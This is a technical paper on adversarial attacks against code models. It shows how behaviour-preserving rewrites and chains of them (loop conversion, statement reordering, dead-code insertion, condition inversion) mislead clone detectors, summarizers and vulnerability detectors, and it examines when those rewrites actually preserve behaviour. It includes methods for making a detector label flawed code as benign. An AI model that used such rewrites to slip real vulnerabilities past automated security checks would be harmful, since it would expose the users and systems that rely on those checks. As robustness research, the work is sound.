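# Searching for chains of structural program rewrites that fool code models

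## Code models and the programs that fool them

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes source code as input and labels, describes, completes or repairs it. Programmers use code models in assistants that finish a line or explain an unfamiliar function, and security teams use them to look for flaws. Early code models were small networks that each did one task. For example, code2vec turns a snippet of code into a fixed-length list of numbers and predicts a name for the snippet from that list; code2seq is a close relative. Later models such as CodeBERT and CodeT5 first learn general patterns from large public collections of code, then get a shorter round of training on one task. General-purpose large language models, which learn from books and scientific papers as well as code, can do many of the same tasks without the second round. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari,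 de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies of how altered programs affect code models, sorts the models into these same groups.

All of these models work from a program's text or from something a tool derives from it, such as a tree of its grammatical parts. Many features of the text do not affect what the program does. A programmer can call a variable `count` or `total`, write a loop with `for` or `while`, and put two unrelated statements in either order. A model's answer about the program should stay the same across all these choices, but it often changes, and an attacker can exploit that.

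### A small function and three tasks

The running example is the following Java function, which counts the array elements above a limit. It is short enough for a reader to check every change by eye.

```java
int countAbove(int[] values, int limit) {
    int count = 0;
    int n = values.length;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        int hit;
        if (values[i] > limit) {
            hit = 1;
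        } else {
            hit = 0;
        }
        count += hit;
    }
    return count;
}
```

The function returns 2 for the array 3, 9, 4, 12 and the limit 5. The first two statements initialise variables, and their order makes no difference because neither uses the value that the other sets. The `for` loop visits each element, the `if`/`else` sets `hit` to 1 or 0, and `count` adds up the hits. The code could be shortened by dropping `hit` and the `else` branch, but the longer form includes one example of each construct that the attacks often alter.

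Most attacks in this field are tested on one of three tasks. One is clone detection, in which the model receives two pieces of code and decides whether they do the same or similar things. For example, if it receives `countAbove` and a version that uses Java's stream functions instead of a loop, the right answer is "clone". The data usually come from BigCloneBench, a collection of labelled pairs. An attack on this task normally changes only one piece of code in the pair, as in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

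In vulnerability detection, a model labels a single function according to whether it contains a security flaw. The Juliet suite, for example, consists of C functions labeled "vulnerable" or "benign". Attackers have an obvious motive to fool such a model. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who keeps the flaw in the code and changes the rest until the model labels it harmless.

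In code summarization, the model writes a short description of what a function does, such as "counts the elements greater than the limit". Researchers score it against a human-written description, often from the CodeSearchNet collection. Predicting a method's name is a smaller version of the same task. Researchers hide the name, such as `countAbove`, and the model has to supply one from the body alone.

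In the review by Asgari and colleagues, 29% of the studies tested clone detection, 29% tested method name prediction, 18% tested summarization, 18% tested authorship attribution (guessing who wrote a piece of code), and 13.5% tested vulnerability detection. The reviewers attributed the popularity of the leading tasks to ready-made datasets, so the ranking is a poor guide to where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

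### Adversarial programs

An adversarial program is a rewritten version of a program that behaves like the original but causes the model to give a wrong answer. Du and colleagues break this into three requirements. Let f be the model, x the original program, y the correct answer and x′ the rewritten program. First, the model must answer correctly for x but not for x′, so f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y. Second, x′ must follow the grammar of its programming language. Third, x′ must give the same results as x for the same inputs.

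The idea came from image recognition, where an attacker changes pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Edits to code are always visible, so in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) instead let the attacker change the text a good deal, provided that the program still does the same job.

Their opening example is a Java method for which code2seq correctly predicts the name `indexOfTarget`. When they add a few logging statements, which print messages while the program runs, the prediction changes to the less precise `search`. The mistake is mild, since a method that returns the position of a target does search for it, but the added lines had nothing to do with how the method finds its target. The example also shows that "the same behaviour" needs a definition. A print statement doesn't change the returned value, but it does add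 output on the screen, which an author may or may not want to count as a change.

The example is from 2020, and models have changed since. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), large language models' predictions of a program's output mostly hold up when its form changes but its meaning does not, with some unexpected exceptions among frontier models. Yet Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, still find the effect in coding agents, which are language models that can read a whole codebase and try out inputs on it. In one case, two successive versions of the networking library Mongoose do the same thing and contain the same vulnerability, but in the second a developer has moved a few lines into a helper function. The agent found the flaw in the first version, but in the second it followed a false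 lead until its budget ran out. The developer did not make that edit to mislead a model. Finding a flaw in a large library also takes much longer than predicting one program's output, so there are more points where a change of form can mislead a model.

### Renaming and structural rewrites

Here, a rewrite is a change to a program's source text that is meant to preserve its behaviour, also called a "semantics-preserving transformation" in the literature. The two basic kinds of rewrite differ in how they change the tree that a compiler builds from the text. The tree's inner nodes stand for constructs such as loops and conditions, and its leaves hold names and constants. Renaming replaces the names of variables, parameters, fields or functions, so it changes only leaves. A structural rewrite changes statements or control flow, and so changes the shape of the tree.

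In the running example, replacing `count` with `total` everywhere is a renaming. Turning the `for` loop into a `while` loop and swapping the first two statements are both structural rewrites.

Renaming a variable or changing a program's structure can be enough to change a model's answer. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) gives an example of renaming. Code2vec correctly named an array-sorting method `sort`, but predicted `contains` after the variable `array` was renamed to `ttypes`. *Testing Neural Program Analyzers* (Rabin, Wang and Alipour, 2019) gives a structural example, a method that checks whether a number is prime. Code2vec named it `isPrime` when it used a `for` loop. When it used a `while` loop instead, the model's top prediction was `skip`, and `isPrime` was not among its top five. The researchers chose both programs as illustrations, so the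 examples show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

Some rewrites change both a program's structure and its wording. Yefet, Alon and Yahav also attacked the sorting method by adding one declaration, `int upperhexdigits;`, of a variable that the method never uses, and the prediction became `escape`. Adding a statement is a structural change, but the attack also chose the variable's name, and a model that relies on names may well have reacted to that. Inserted print statements raise the same problem because their messages contain words. The loop conversion is a cleaner case because it needs no new name or string. Testing whether a structural change fools a model by itself requires separating the effect of inserted words from that of inserted statements.

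### What the attacker can observe

Attacks that rewrite the input leave the model unchanged. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) classes them as evasion attacks, separate from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data or the training process, and from privacy attacks. Evasion attacks depend heavily on what the attacker can see. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) divides attacks on image models into those that use gradients, those that use scores and those that use only the final decision, and the same division works for code.

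A gradient attack, also called a white-box attack, needs access to the model's internals. Training a neural network involves computing how its error would change if each internal weight moved slightly, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Yefet, Alon and Yahav hold the weights fixed and run the same calculation on the input. They represent a variable's name as a list with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary, with 1 at the current name and 0 everywhere else. The result of the calculation, the gradient, estimates for each entry how far a shift towards that name would push the model towards the wrong answer. The attack takes the name with the highest value, renames the variable throughout the program and runs the model again, repeating these steps if the answer has not changed. The attacker can aim for a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack), as with `contains`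 above, or accept any wrong answer (a non-targeted attack).

Gradients can guide the choice of names because one name can replace another in the same slot. Changing a `for` loop into a `while` loop is not a substitution of this kind. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the space of such tree rewrites is not differentiable, so there is no gradient for choosing which structural rewrite to try next. Structural attacks are therefore search problems, in which even an attacker with complete access to the model has to build the rewritten programs and compare the results.

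A black-box attack works only from the model's outputs. The attack is easier when these include a confidence score. Suppose a vulnerability detector labels `countAbove` benign with confidence 0.97. Converting the loop lowers the confidence to 0.81, while swapping the initialisations leaves it at 0.97. Neither rewrite changes the label, but the drop gives the attacker a reason to keep the converted loop and build on it. With answer-only access, the attacker sees "benign" all three times and can't tell which rewrite came closer to changing the label.

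Summarization falls between these cases. The attacker receives a sentence without a score, but can compute one by comparing the sentence with a reference description. Duan and colleagues do this and acknowledge that it requires having the correct description in advance. They therefore present their method as a way to test robustness in controlled conditions, and do not claim to have shown a label-free attack on a live service.

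### Queries and the attack success rate

The model under attack is called the target model, and each call to it on a candidate program is a query. Researchers mainly measure how much work an attack takes by the average number of queries per attacked program. Queries take computing time, and on a commercial service they cost money. They can also expose the attacker, because a burst of near-identical requests looks suspicious, as Du and colleagues note. The query count doesn't include all the work, however. Duan and colleagues use a separate language model to write candidate rewrites, and calls to that model count only toward the running time.

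The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack makes the target model fail. The attacked inputs are normally those the model originally got right, because the attack didn't cause the model's existing mistakes. If a detector labels 640 of 1,000 functions correctly and an attack finds adversarial versions of 160 of those 640, the success rate is 25%. The weaker the model, the more inputs this filter removes. The detectors that Duan and colleagues attacked were right on fewer than two thirds of the Juliet functions, so the filter removed over a third of the test set.

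A model that predicts labels fails when it gives the wrong one. A generated sentence can be partly wrong, so both groups count an attack as successful when the sentence's BLEU-4 score against the reference falls to zero. BLEU-4 measures how much two texts overlap in runs of up to four consecutive words. Duan and colleagues also leave out any function whose summary scored zero before the attack. The zero-score criterion is easy to apply but rather crude. "Returns how many entries exceed the threshold" is an accurate summary of `countAbove`, but it shares no run of four words with "counts the elements greater than the limit". A success rate for summarization can therefore include cases in which the model phrased a correct answer differently.

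On every task, success rates also depend on how good the search is. A successful attack produces an adversarial program that anyone can inspect, but a failed attack means only that the search ran out of candidates or budget. A better search might still find a program that works.

### Two questions about chains

An attacker can apply several rewrites in sequence to the same program, and such a sequence is called a chain. A k-step adversary may use any chain of k rewrites from a fixed set. On `countAbove`, a three-step chain might swap the initialisations, convert the loop, and then invert the condition while exchanging the two branches. Each further step multiplies the number of possible programs, and testing each one takes a query. How quickly does the number of queries rise as chains get longer, and how much of that increase can a well-designed search avoid?

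Searching for long chains of structural rewrites is worthwhile only if the chains expose failures that a simpler attack would miss. The obvious simpler attack is renaming, which Asgari and colleagues found in 86.5% of the studies they reviewed, more than any other rewrite; 58% used changes to control flow. If renaming already breaks the model on every program where a chain would, the search for chains is unnecessary. Otherwise, a model that has passed a renaming test may still fail on code that someone has only reorganised. Asgari and colleagues listed the combined effect of several rewrites among the topics that still needed study in 2025.

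## Structural rewrites and when they preserve behaviour

Every structural rewrite preserves a program's behaviour only under certain conditions, and a tool that ignores them can produce a program that crashes, hangs or returns a different result.

### Loop conversion

Converting a `for` loop into a `while` loop splits up the loop's header. The initialisation goes in front of the loop, the condition stays, and the update goes to the end of the body. In `countAbove` the result is:

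```java
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    int hit;
    if (values[i] > limit) {
        hit = 1;
    } else {
        hit = 0;
    }
    count += hit;
    i++;
}
```

The rewrite is safe as long as nothing in the body can skip the update in its new place. A `continue` statement does exactly that. It ends the current pass early, and in a `for` loop the update still runs afterwards. Here is a shorter way to write the same count:

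```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (values[i] <= limit) continue;
    count++;
}
```

If a tool moves `i++` to the end of this body, the loop never finishes for the array 3, 9, 4, 12 and the limit 5. The first element is not above the limit, so `continue` skips `i++` and the loop keeps testing the same element. A tool can avoid this by copying the update in front of each such `continue` or by leaving the loop unchanged.

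*Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for this conversion, part of CloneGen, a tool that rewrites C programs to test clone detectors. The rule puts the update at the end of the body, whatever the body contains, so applying it literally to the loop above gives the version that hangs. The reverse rule is safe for any body. It leaves two slots of the `for` header empty, so `while (i < n)` becomes `for (; i < n; )`.

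### Statement reordering

The first two statements of `countAbove` can trade places:

```java
int n = values.length;
int count = 0;
```

Swapping two neighbouring statements preserves behaviour if neither writes a variable that the other reads or writes, and if their order cannot be observed from outside the program. If both print something, for example, the swap can change the output. In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) allow swaps only between independent statements in the same basic block, a run of statements that always execute together, in order.

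The converted loop shows what goes wrong otherwise. Its last two statements, `count += hit;` and `i++;`, use different variables and can swap. But `i++` can't move to the top of the body:

```java
while (i < n) {
    i++;
    int hit;
    if (values[i] > limit) {
        hit = 1;
    } else {
        hit = 0;
    }
    count += hit;
}
```

Moving `i++` above the `if` still compiles, but the loop then skips the first element and, on the last pass, reads past the end of the array, which makes Java throw an exception. The order matters because the `if` reads `i`.

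A filter that only checks whether a statement uses an earlier result can miss dependencies. It would allow swapping the statements in `x = y; y = 3;`, which gives `x` the value 3. Comparing variable names can also miss dependencies. The statements `a[0] = 1;` and `x = b[0];` share no variables, but if the caller passed the same array as both `a` and `b`, their order determines the value of `x`.

### Dead-code insertion

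Dead code is code that has no effect on the result. Some of it never runs, such as the second line here:

```java
int n = values.length;
if (false) { int spare = 0; }
```

Ramakrishnan and colleagues add a block of this kind at the beginning or end of a method. CloneGen adds `if (0) return 0;` inside the body of an existing `if`. Code that never runs can't change a result, but it still has to follow the language's rules. A Java compiler rejects any statement after the final `return` of `countAbove`, because execution can't reach it, so a block added at the end of this method has to go just before that `return`. In a C function that returns nothing, `return 0` is an error even if it never runs.

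Inserted code that does run needs more care. Rabin and colleagues declare a string that nothing uses, which is harmless. The following line looks just as harmless:

```java
int n = values.length;
int last = values[n - 1];
```

Nothing uses `last`, but for an empty array the rewritten method tries to read element −1 and throws an exception, while the original returns 0. Duan and colleagues have a language model write the inserted lines and tell it not to write any that throw exceptions. The `last` line would still pass their later automatic check, which tests whether the original statements are intact and whether the new ones assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere.

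Ramakrishnan and colleagues count inserting a print statement as semantics-preserving, although it changes the program's output. An extra log line rarely matters in a large application, but it makes the answer wrong when the printed output is the answer, as in most programming contests.

CloneGen has a riskier rewrite that goes the other way. Zhang and colleagues describe it as deleting comments and debugging messages, but the formal rule covers every `printf` call whose arguments are constants. They apply it to students' and contestants' solutions to programming problems, so a solution that has to print "yes" or "no" would no longer print its answer.

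### Condition inversion

An `if` with two branches does the same thing when a tool negates its condition and exchanges the branches. In `countAbove`, the negation of "greater than" is "less than or equal to":

```java
if (values[i] <= limit) {
    hit = 0;
} else {
    hit = 1;
}
```

For whole numbers exactly one of the two comparisons is true, so the rewrite is safe. It fails for floating-point numbers because they include NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as 0.0 divided by 0.0, and every ordering comparison with NaN is false. Suppose `countAbove` received an array of the `double` values 3, NaN, 4 and 12, with the limit 5. The original method evaluates NaN > 5 as false, doesn't count NaN, and returns 1. The rewritten method evaluates NaN <= 5 as false too, but this sends it to the `else` branch, so it counts NaN and returns 2. Writing the condition as `!(values[i] > limit)`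 is less elegant but correct for every value. A tool has to know the types of both operands to use the shorter form safely.

CloneGen has a related rewrite that turns `a < b` into `b > a`. It preserves behaviour when an operand is NaN, since both comparisons are false, but it can change behaviour when evaluating the operands has side effects. If `next()` reads the next number from a file, `next() < next()` tests whether the first number is smaller than the second. The rewrite gives `next() > next()`, which in Java tests whether the first is larger.

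### Loop unrolling

Unrolling copies a loop's body in front of the loop, so that the first pass runs as separate code. Ramakrishnan and colleagues unroll only `while` loops. On `countAbove` an attacker therefore has to convert the loop first, which makes this a two-step chain whose first step creates the site for the second. One way to write the result is:

```java
int i = 0;
if (i < n) {
    // the loop body, including i++
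}
while (i < n) {
    // the same body again
}
```

The `if` keeps the body from running when the array is empty. The copy is safe when the body contains no `break` or `continue` that refers to this loop, since outside the loop they would apply to an enclosing statement or be invalid.

CloneGen's rule for `do` loops has this problem. A `do` loop runs its body once before it tests the condition, so the rule copies the body to the front and turns the rest into a `while` loop. Take a loop that looks for the first element above the limit:

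```java
do {
    if (values[i] > limit) break;
    i++;
} while (i < n);
```

The rule gives:

```java
if (values[i] > limit) break;
i++;
while (i < n) {
    if (values[i] > limit) break;
    i++;
}
```

The first `break` is now outside any loop, so the compiler rejects the program. If the `do` loop were inside another loop, such as one over the rows of a table, the program would compile, but that `break` would end the outer loop at the first row whose first element is above the limit. The program would then skip all later rows without an error message.

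### Wrapping in try/catch

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also enclose a whole method in a `try` block whose handler passes on whatever it catches. For `countAbove`:

```java
int countAbove(int[] values, int limit) {
    try {
        int count = 0;
        // the rest of the original body
        return count;
    } catch (RuntimeException e) {
        throw e;
    }
}
```

The handler must rethrow the exception it caught. If `values` is `null`, the original method throws a `NullPointerException`, and so does this one. A handler that returned 0 would turn a crash into a plausible answer. A handler that threw a new exception with the old one stored inside it would also change behaviour, though less obviously, because a caller that catches `NullPointerException` would no longer catch it. If the `try` block covers only part of the method, later code must not use variables declared inside the block,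 because they go out of scope at its closing brace.

### Why no tool can decide equivalence in general

No checker can determine, for arbitrary programs, whether a rewrite has preserved behaviour. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, give this as their reason for building safety conditions into their rewrites, and Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, trace the result to a theorem that Rice published in 1953.

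No checker can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Suppose we insert any program P that needs no input and prints nothing before the first line of `countAbove`. If P eventually stops, the new method returns the same counts as the old one. If P runs forever, the new method never returns. Deciding whether the two methods are equivalent would therefore also decide whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that for every program.

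The proof concerns arbitrary pairs of programs, so it is still possible to prove that a particular rule is safe under a particular condition. For example, swapping two initialisations is safe if they are independent. Rewriting tools rely on such proofs. But the condition itself may be undecidable, such as whether `a` and `b` can ever be the same array. A cautious tool skips the rewrite whenever it can't establish the condition, so it misses some sites where the rewrite would have been safe.

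### What the tools analyse

Quiring and colleagues attack models that guess a program's author. They use a tree search to pick chains from 36 rewrites for C and C++. They build the rewrites on Clang, a compiler front end, and use four representations of the program.

A program's grammatical parts form a tree, called the abstract syntax tree. A rewrite replaces one branch of this tree with another.

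The control-flow graph has a node for each statement and an arrow from it to each statement that can run next. In a `for` loop with a `continue`, an arrow goes from the `continue` directly to the update. A tool can use this graph to avoid moving the update to a place the arrow would bypass.

Use-define chains connect each use of a variable with the assignments that could have supplied its value. For `count += hit;` the chain leads back to both `hit = 1;` and `hit = 0;`, so a tool can use it to rule out moving the addition above the `if`.

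The declaration-reference map links a declaration to every later mention of the variable. For `int hit;` it lists the two assignments and the addition. Any rewrite that renames a variable or changes its type needs this map, because every mention has to change too.

The 5 control-flow rewrites use the tree, the graph and the chains, while the 14 that alter declarations use the tree and the map. One rewrite replaces C++ output through `cout` with a C-style `printf` call. To keep the same number of decimal places, it searches the control-flow graph for the last statement that set the precision, which may be far above the line that prints.

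These analyses don't always ensure that a rewrite preserves behaviour. One rewrite replaces a growable C++ string with a fixed-size array, and Quiring and colleagues note that the two are not strictly equivalent. In their example the array has room for 1,000 characters, so a longer input would overflow it. As a final check, they ran every rewritten program on the official test input of its contest problem, and the output never changed. They acknowledge that this can't guarantee the same behaviour on all inputs.

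CloneGen relies on much less program analysis. Zhang and colleagues wrote its 15 operators in TXL, a language for transforming text by grammar patterns, and report that the operators use only lexical analysis, with no control-flow or dependence graph. They state that all 15 guarantee the same semantics, but the `continue`, `break` and `printf` cases contradict this for the rules as published. The reordering rule requires that the two statements have no data or control dependency. The program text is enough to check this for two plain assignments to different variables, but pointers and arrays need further analysis.

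Other groups check the programs after rewriting them. Rabin and colleagues inspected by hand a sample of their 2.8 million rewritten Java methods. Hooda and colleagues have a language model invent new Python rewrites and write the code that applies them, then check the rewritten programs with unit tests. For each of the 20 new rewrites, they count how many of 1,000 programs changed and still passed the tests. The counts range from 11 to 840. A low count could mean that the rewrite applied to few programs or that it broke many.

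### How valid Strike's variants are

Strike, the attack framework that Duan and colleagues presented in September 2026, provides the most detailed recent evidence. It applies structural rewrites in stages and then renames identifiers. Because a language model writes the structural changes, there is no fixed rule that could be proven to preserve behaviour in advance, so the changes have to be checked afterwards.

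The first check is static, so it inspects the code without running it. For a replaced loop or condition, it compares the condition, body, initialisation, update and any jumps with those of the original. For reordering, it requires the same statements, with every apparent dependency still in its original order. For renaming, it looks for missed occurrences and clashes with existing names. Each variant passes, fails or stays unverified.

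| Rewrite | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-code insertion | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Control structure replacement | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Statement reordering | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

Control structure replacement, which includes loop conversion, has the lowest pass rate. The check was inconclusive for three quarters of the variants that did not pass. This may be because the rewrite moves and rephrases code, whereas the checks for other rewrites can mostly look for text that should have stayed the same.

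The second check runs the programs. Most datasets in this field consist of isolated functions that can't run alone, but the Juliet functions belong to complete C programs with test cases. Duan and colleagues put each rewritten function back into its source file, compiled both versions the same way, and compared their behaviour. Vulnerable functions had to produce the same category of failure as before, and harmless ones had to finish normally and print the same output.

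The runtime check covered 87.80% to 88.29% of the eligible functions, depending on the target model. Of those, 98.39% to 98.78% kept their original verdict. The unchecked 12% or so includes any variants that don't compile, so these don't count as failures. If every unchecked variant were broken, the share that kept its verdict would drop to about 86 or 87%. The true figure is probably well above that, since some functions were unusable for other reasons, such as test cases that gave no reliable result. No variants were run for clone detection or summarization.

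### How errors add up over a chain

A chain is valid only if every rewrite in it is. If each rewrite is valid with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of k rewrites is valid with probability p to the power k. For a Strike variant that has undergone all four types of rewrite, the static pass rates multiply to

0.9872 × 0.9264 × 0.9791 × 0.9958 ≈ 0.892,

or about 89%. Many variants contain fewer than four types, because Strike stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer.

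Multiplying the pass rates assumes that failures are independent. This is a guess, but it makes little difference for a chain this short. If no function failed more than one check, the four shortfalls would add up to 11.15 percentage points, leaving 88.85% of functions passing all four. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, that share would equal the lowest single rate, 92.64%. These figures also count unverified variants as not passed, though many of them may preserve behaviour. Counting only definite failures, the same multiplication gives about 96%.

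Longer chains of rewrites are less likely to be valid. If each rewrite is valid 98% of the time, a chain of ten is valid 82% of the time and a chain of twenty 67%. At 92.64%, the rate for control structure replacement, a chain of ten is valid 47% of the time. A search can avoid most of these failures by testing the program after every step. Hooda and colleagues do this and discard any candidate that no longer parses or no longer matches the original, so only errors that the tests miss can accumulate.

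An invalid variant inflates the attack success rate because the model's answer is counted as a mistake even though the program's correct answer has changed. In the earlier example, 160 successes on 640 functions gave a rate of 25%. If 11% of those 160 variants are invalid, about 18 successes no longer count and the rate falls to roughly 22%.

The real error can be larger than this estimate because the search keeps variants that change the model's answer. Suppose a C function reads an array element before it checks the index, and a careless reordering puts the check first. This repairs the flaw, so a good detector correctly changes its answer to "benign", but the change is counted as a successful attack. The better the model, the larger the share of its apparent failures that can come from such broken variants, and a perfect model's apparent failures would all come from them.

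In Strike's own evaluation, discarding variants with a changed verdict lowered the success rate only slightly. On the Juliet functions that Duan and colleagues could run, the rate was 97.83% to 98.82% before discarding and 96.35% to 97.62% afterwards. But the attack fooled these detectors on almost every function, so invalid variants could hardly make a difference. Discarding variants only at the end can also make an attack look weaker than it is, because a search that had rejected a broken variant at once could have gone on to find a valid one.

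## Chains of rewrites and how many there are

An attacker who combines several rewrites has to choose which ones to use, in what order and at which sites. The number of possibilities grows so quickly that it limits every search method in this field.

### What the k-step adversary looks for

Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a chain relative to a fixed set of rewrites, T. A chain q lists rewrites t₁, t₂, …, tₖ from T, and the same rewrite may appear more than once. Applying q to a program x means applying t₁ to x, then t₂ to the result, and so on:

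q(x) = tₖ(… t₂(t₁(x)) …).

The k-step adversary wants the chain that makes the model do worst. The loss, L, measures how badly the model does. It is the number that training reduces, and a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. In the earlier example, converting the loop of `countAbove` lowered a detector's confidence from 0.97 to 0.81, which raises the loss from 0.03 to 0.21. With only two labels, the answer changes once the loss passes 0.69, the value for a probability of one half. If w stands for the model's weights and y for the correct answer, the adversary's task is to

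maximise L(w, q(x), y) over all chains q of at most k rewrites from T.

Some rewrites also need a name or a string, such as the name of an inserted variable. These rewrites first produce a sketch, which is a rewritten program with holes where the names or strings will go. The adversary then maximises over both the chains and the words that fill the holes.

Chains of at most k steps can reach programs that chains of exactly k steps cannot. If T contains only the swap of the first two statements of `countAbove`, a chain of exactly two steps always gives back the original. Adding an identity rewrite, which changes nothing, to T removes the difference, because it can pad any shorter chain to k steps.

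Most attackers don't need the most damaging chain. Quiring and colleagues look for any chain that makes the model name the wrong author, and they prefer short ones because these are harder to notice. The most damaging chain matters more to someone defending a model, because if the model still gives the right answer on the resulting variant, no chain of the same length from the same set of rewrites can fool it on that program.

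### Why order matters

One rewrite can create the site for another. The set that Ramakrishnan and colleagues use includes a rewrite that replaces the literals `true` and `false` with equivalent comparisons. `countAbove` contains neither literal, so the rewrite can do nothing there. But if the attacker first inserts the dead line `if (false) { int spare = 0; }`, it has a site and can produce:

```java
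if (1 != 1) { int spare = 0; }
```

In the opposite order, the replacement has nothing to replace and the program ends up with `if (false)`, so the same two rewrites can produce different programs.

A rewrite can also destroy a site. Rabin and colleagues allow swaps only within a basic block, and an `if` ends a block, so inserting the dead line between the first two statements of `countAbove` prevents the swap. Swapping first and inserting afterwards works. Unrolling creates sites because it copies the loop body. The copy contains a second `if (values[i] > limit)`, so an attacker can invert one condition and leave the other unchanged.

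CloneGen, the clone-rewriting tool of Zhang and colleagues, has a rule that turns `else if` into a nested `else { if … }` and another that turns it back. A chain that applies both at the same site wastes two steps. Going back doesn't always restore the original, however. If CloneGen's rules convert the loop of `countAbove` to a `while` loop and then back to a `for` loop, the result is a third version:

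```java
int i = 0;
for (; i < n; ) {
    // the original body, followed by i++
}
```

Other rules only go one way. Both `i++` and `i += 1` become `i = i + 1`, and no rule in the set restores either of them.

### Rewrites that only work together

Even when two rewrites don't affect each other's sites, their effects on the model can depend on each other. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested each of their eight rewrites alone on a sequence model, which takes a method as input in the form of a sequence of word fragments. Unrolling `while` loops had no effect on the model's score alone, but it made the other attacks stronger when combined with them. It is the only one of the eight that adds no new name or string. Many methods contain no `while` loop, which may partly explain why unrolling had no effect alone.

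Quiring and colleagues show a similar case in a short C++ program, where converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop and replacing C++ output with `printf` together shift the attribution from one programmer to another. They point out that a single rewrite need not change the model's score. One of the models they attack is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the author. A tree changes its vote only when a measured feature of the code crosses a threshold, so a rewrite can move a feature most of the way to the threshold without changing the score. An attacker who keeps only the rewrites that lower the score immediately would discard that rewrite.

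There is also evidence that rewrites which work separately tend to work better together. *XOXO* (2025), which attacks AI coding assistants through the surrounding code they read as context, tests pairs of rewrites that each lowered the model's confidence. Across two code generation datasets and several open models, applying both rewrites lowered confidence further than the more effective one did alone, and the chance of seeing such a result without a real effect was below 2 in 10 billion.

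That tiny probability concerns only whether the effect exists, not its size or how many pairs follow the pattern. All the rewrites replaced identifiers, so the result may not carry over to rewrites of loops and conditions. The test also excluded rewrites that had no effect on their own, and unrolling turned out to be that kind of rewrite.

### Counting ordered chains

A set T of rewrites gives |T|ᵏ ordered chains of k steps, since each step can be any rewrite in T. Eight rewrites and five steps give 8⁵ = 32,768 chains. A computer can easily list that many, but each test set that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used contains 20,000 methods, so trying every chain on every method would require about 655 million variants per test set. Quiring and colleagues use 36 rewrites, and their search looks up to five steps ahead from each program it selects. That gives over 60 million possible sequences per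 selected program, and the finished chain can be longer than five steps.

The formula can count too many chains for a particular program. `countAbove` refers to no fields and has no `while` loop, so two of the eight rewrites of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, renaming fields and unrolling, can never change it. Only 6⁵ = 7,776 of the 32,768 chains avoid both, so more than three quarters contain at least one step that changes nothing.

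The formula can also undercount chains, because it treats each kind of rewrite as a single choice even when it could apply at several sites in the program. Quiring and colleagues pick the site pseudo-randomly, so the same list of rewrites can produce different programs. *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on vulnerability detectors that process programs as graphs, uses composite rewrites that combine several sites and several rules. If each site counts as a separate choice, the base of the power is the number of sites, so a program with 45 sites has 45⁵, or about 185 million, ordered five-step chains.

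### One switch per site

CloneGen counts in a different way. It scans the original program for sites and gives each one a bit, which is 1 if the tool rewrites the site and 0 if it leaves the site alone. Zhang and colleagues work this out for a short C program that pays out a sum of money in as few banknotes as possible:

| Kind of site | Number of bits |
|---|---|
| Constants to rewrite as an expression | 18 |
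| Variables to rename | 5 |
| Blocks that can take junk code | 5 |
| `for` loops | 4 |
| Comparisons to turn round | 4 |
| Increments such as `i++` | 4 |
| Variable definitions to split | 2 |
| Groups of statements to reorder | 2 |
| Updates such as `i += 1` | 1 |

The total is 45 bits, so there are 2⁴⁵ settings, or about 35 trillion. Without the constants there would be 2²⁷ settings, about 134 million, and without the variable names as well there would be 2²², about 4.2 million. An attacker interested only in loops, statements and conditions therefore has a much smaller space to search, though it is still large if every candidate requires a query.

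The 35 trillion settings include those that change all 45 sites at once. An attacker who changes at most five sites has about 1.4 million settings to choose from, far fewer than the 185 million ordered five-step chains on the same sites. The number is smaller because the bits record only which sites change, not the order of the changes.

The encoding ignores order and assigns bits only to sites in the original program, so it leaves out sites that earlier rewrites create. For example, CloneGen can turn a `switch` statement into a series of `else if` branches, and it has a rule for nesting such branches, but this nesting has no bit because the branches aren't in the original program. The tool's reinforcement-learning strategy avoids this by choosing rewrites one at a time, each based on the program as rewritten so far. A bit also doesn't specify the details of a rewrite. CloneGen can write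 the constant 8 as the difference of many pairs of numbers, and a single bit stands for all of them.

### Different chains, same program

The running example is small enough for an exact count of the chains that lead to the same program. Suppose an attacker has eight moves. Three are on/off rewrites that swap the first two statements, convert the loop between `for` and `while`, or invert the condition and exchange its branches. Applying one a second time undoes it. Each of the other five inserts the dead line `if (false) { int spare = 0; }` in a different place: at the top of the method, after the two initialisations, at the start of the loop body, before `count += hit;`, or before the `return`. None of these positions separates the two initialisations, so the moves don't interfere with one another.

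| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordered chains of exactly four moves | 4,096 |
| Different programs those chains produce | 259 |
| Different programs from chains of at most four moves | 363 |
| Those with at most one inserted line | 48 |

There are 8⁴ = 4,096 chains. They produce so few programs partly because order makes no difference here. Swapping the initialisations, converting the loop, inverting the condition and inserting one line gives the same program in any of the 24 possible orders. Repetition accounts for the rest, since two swaps cancel out.

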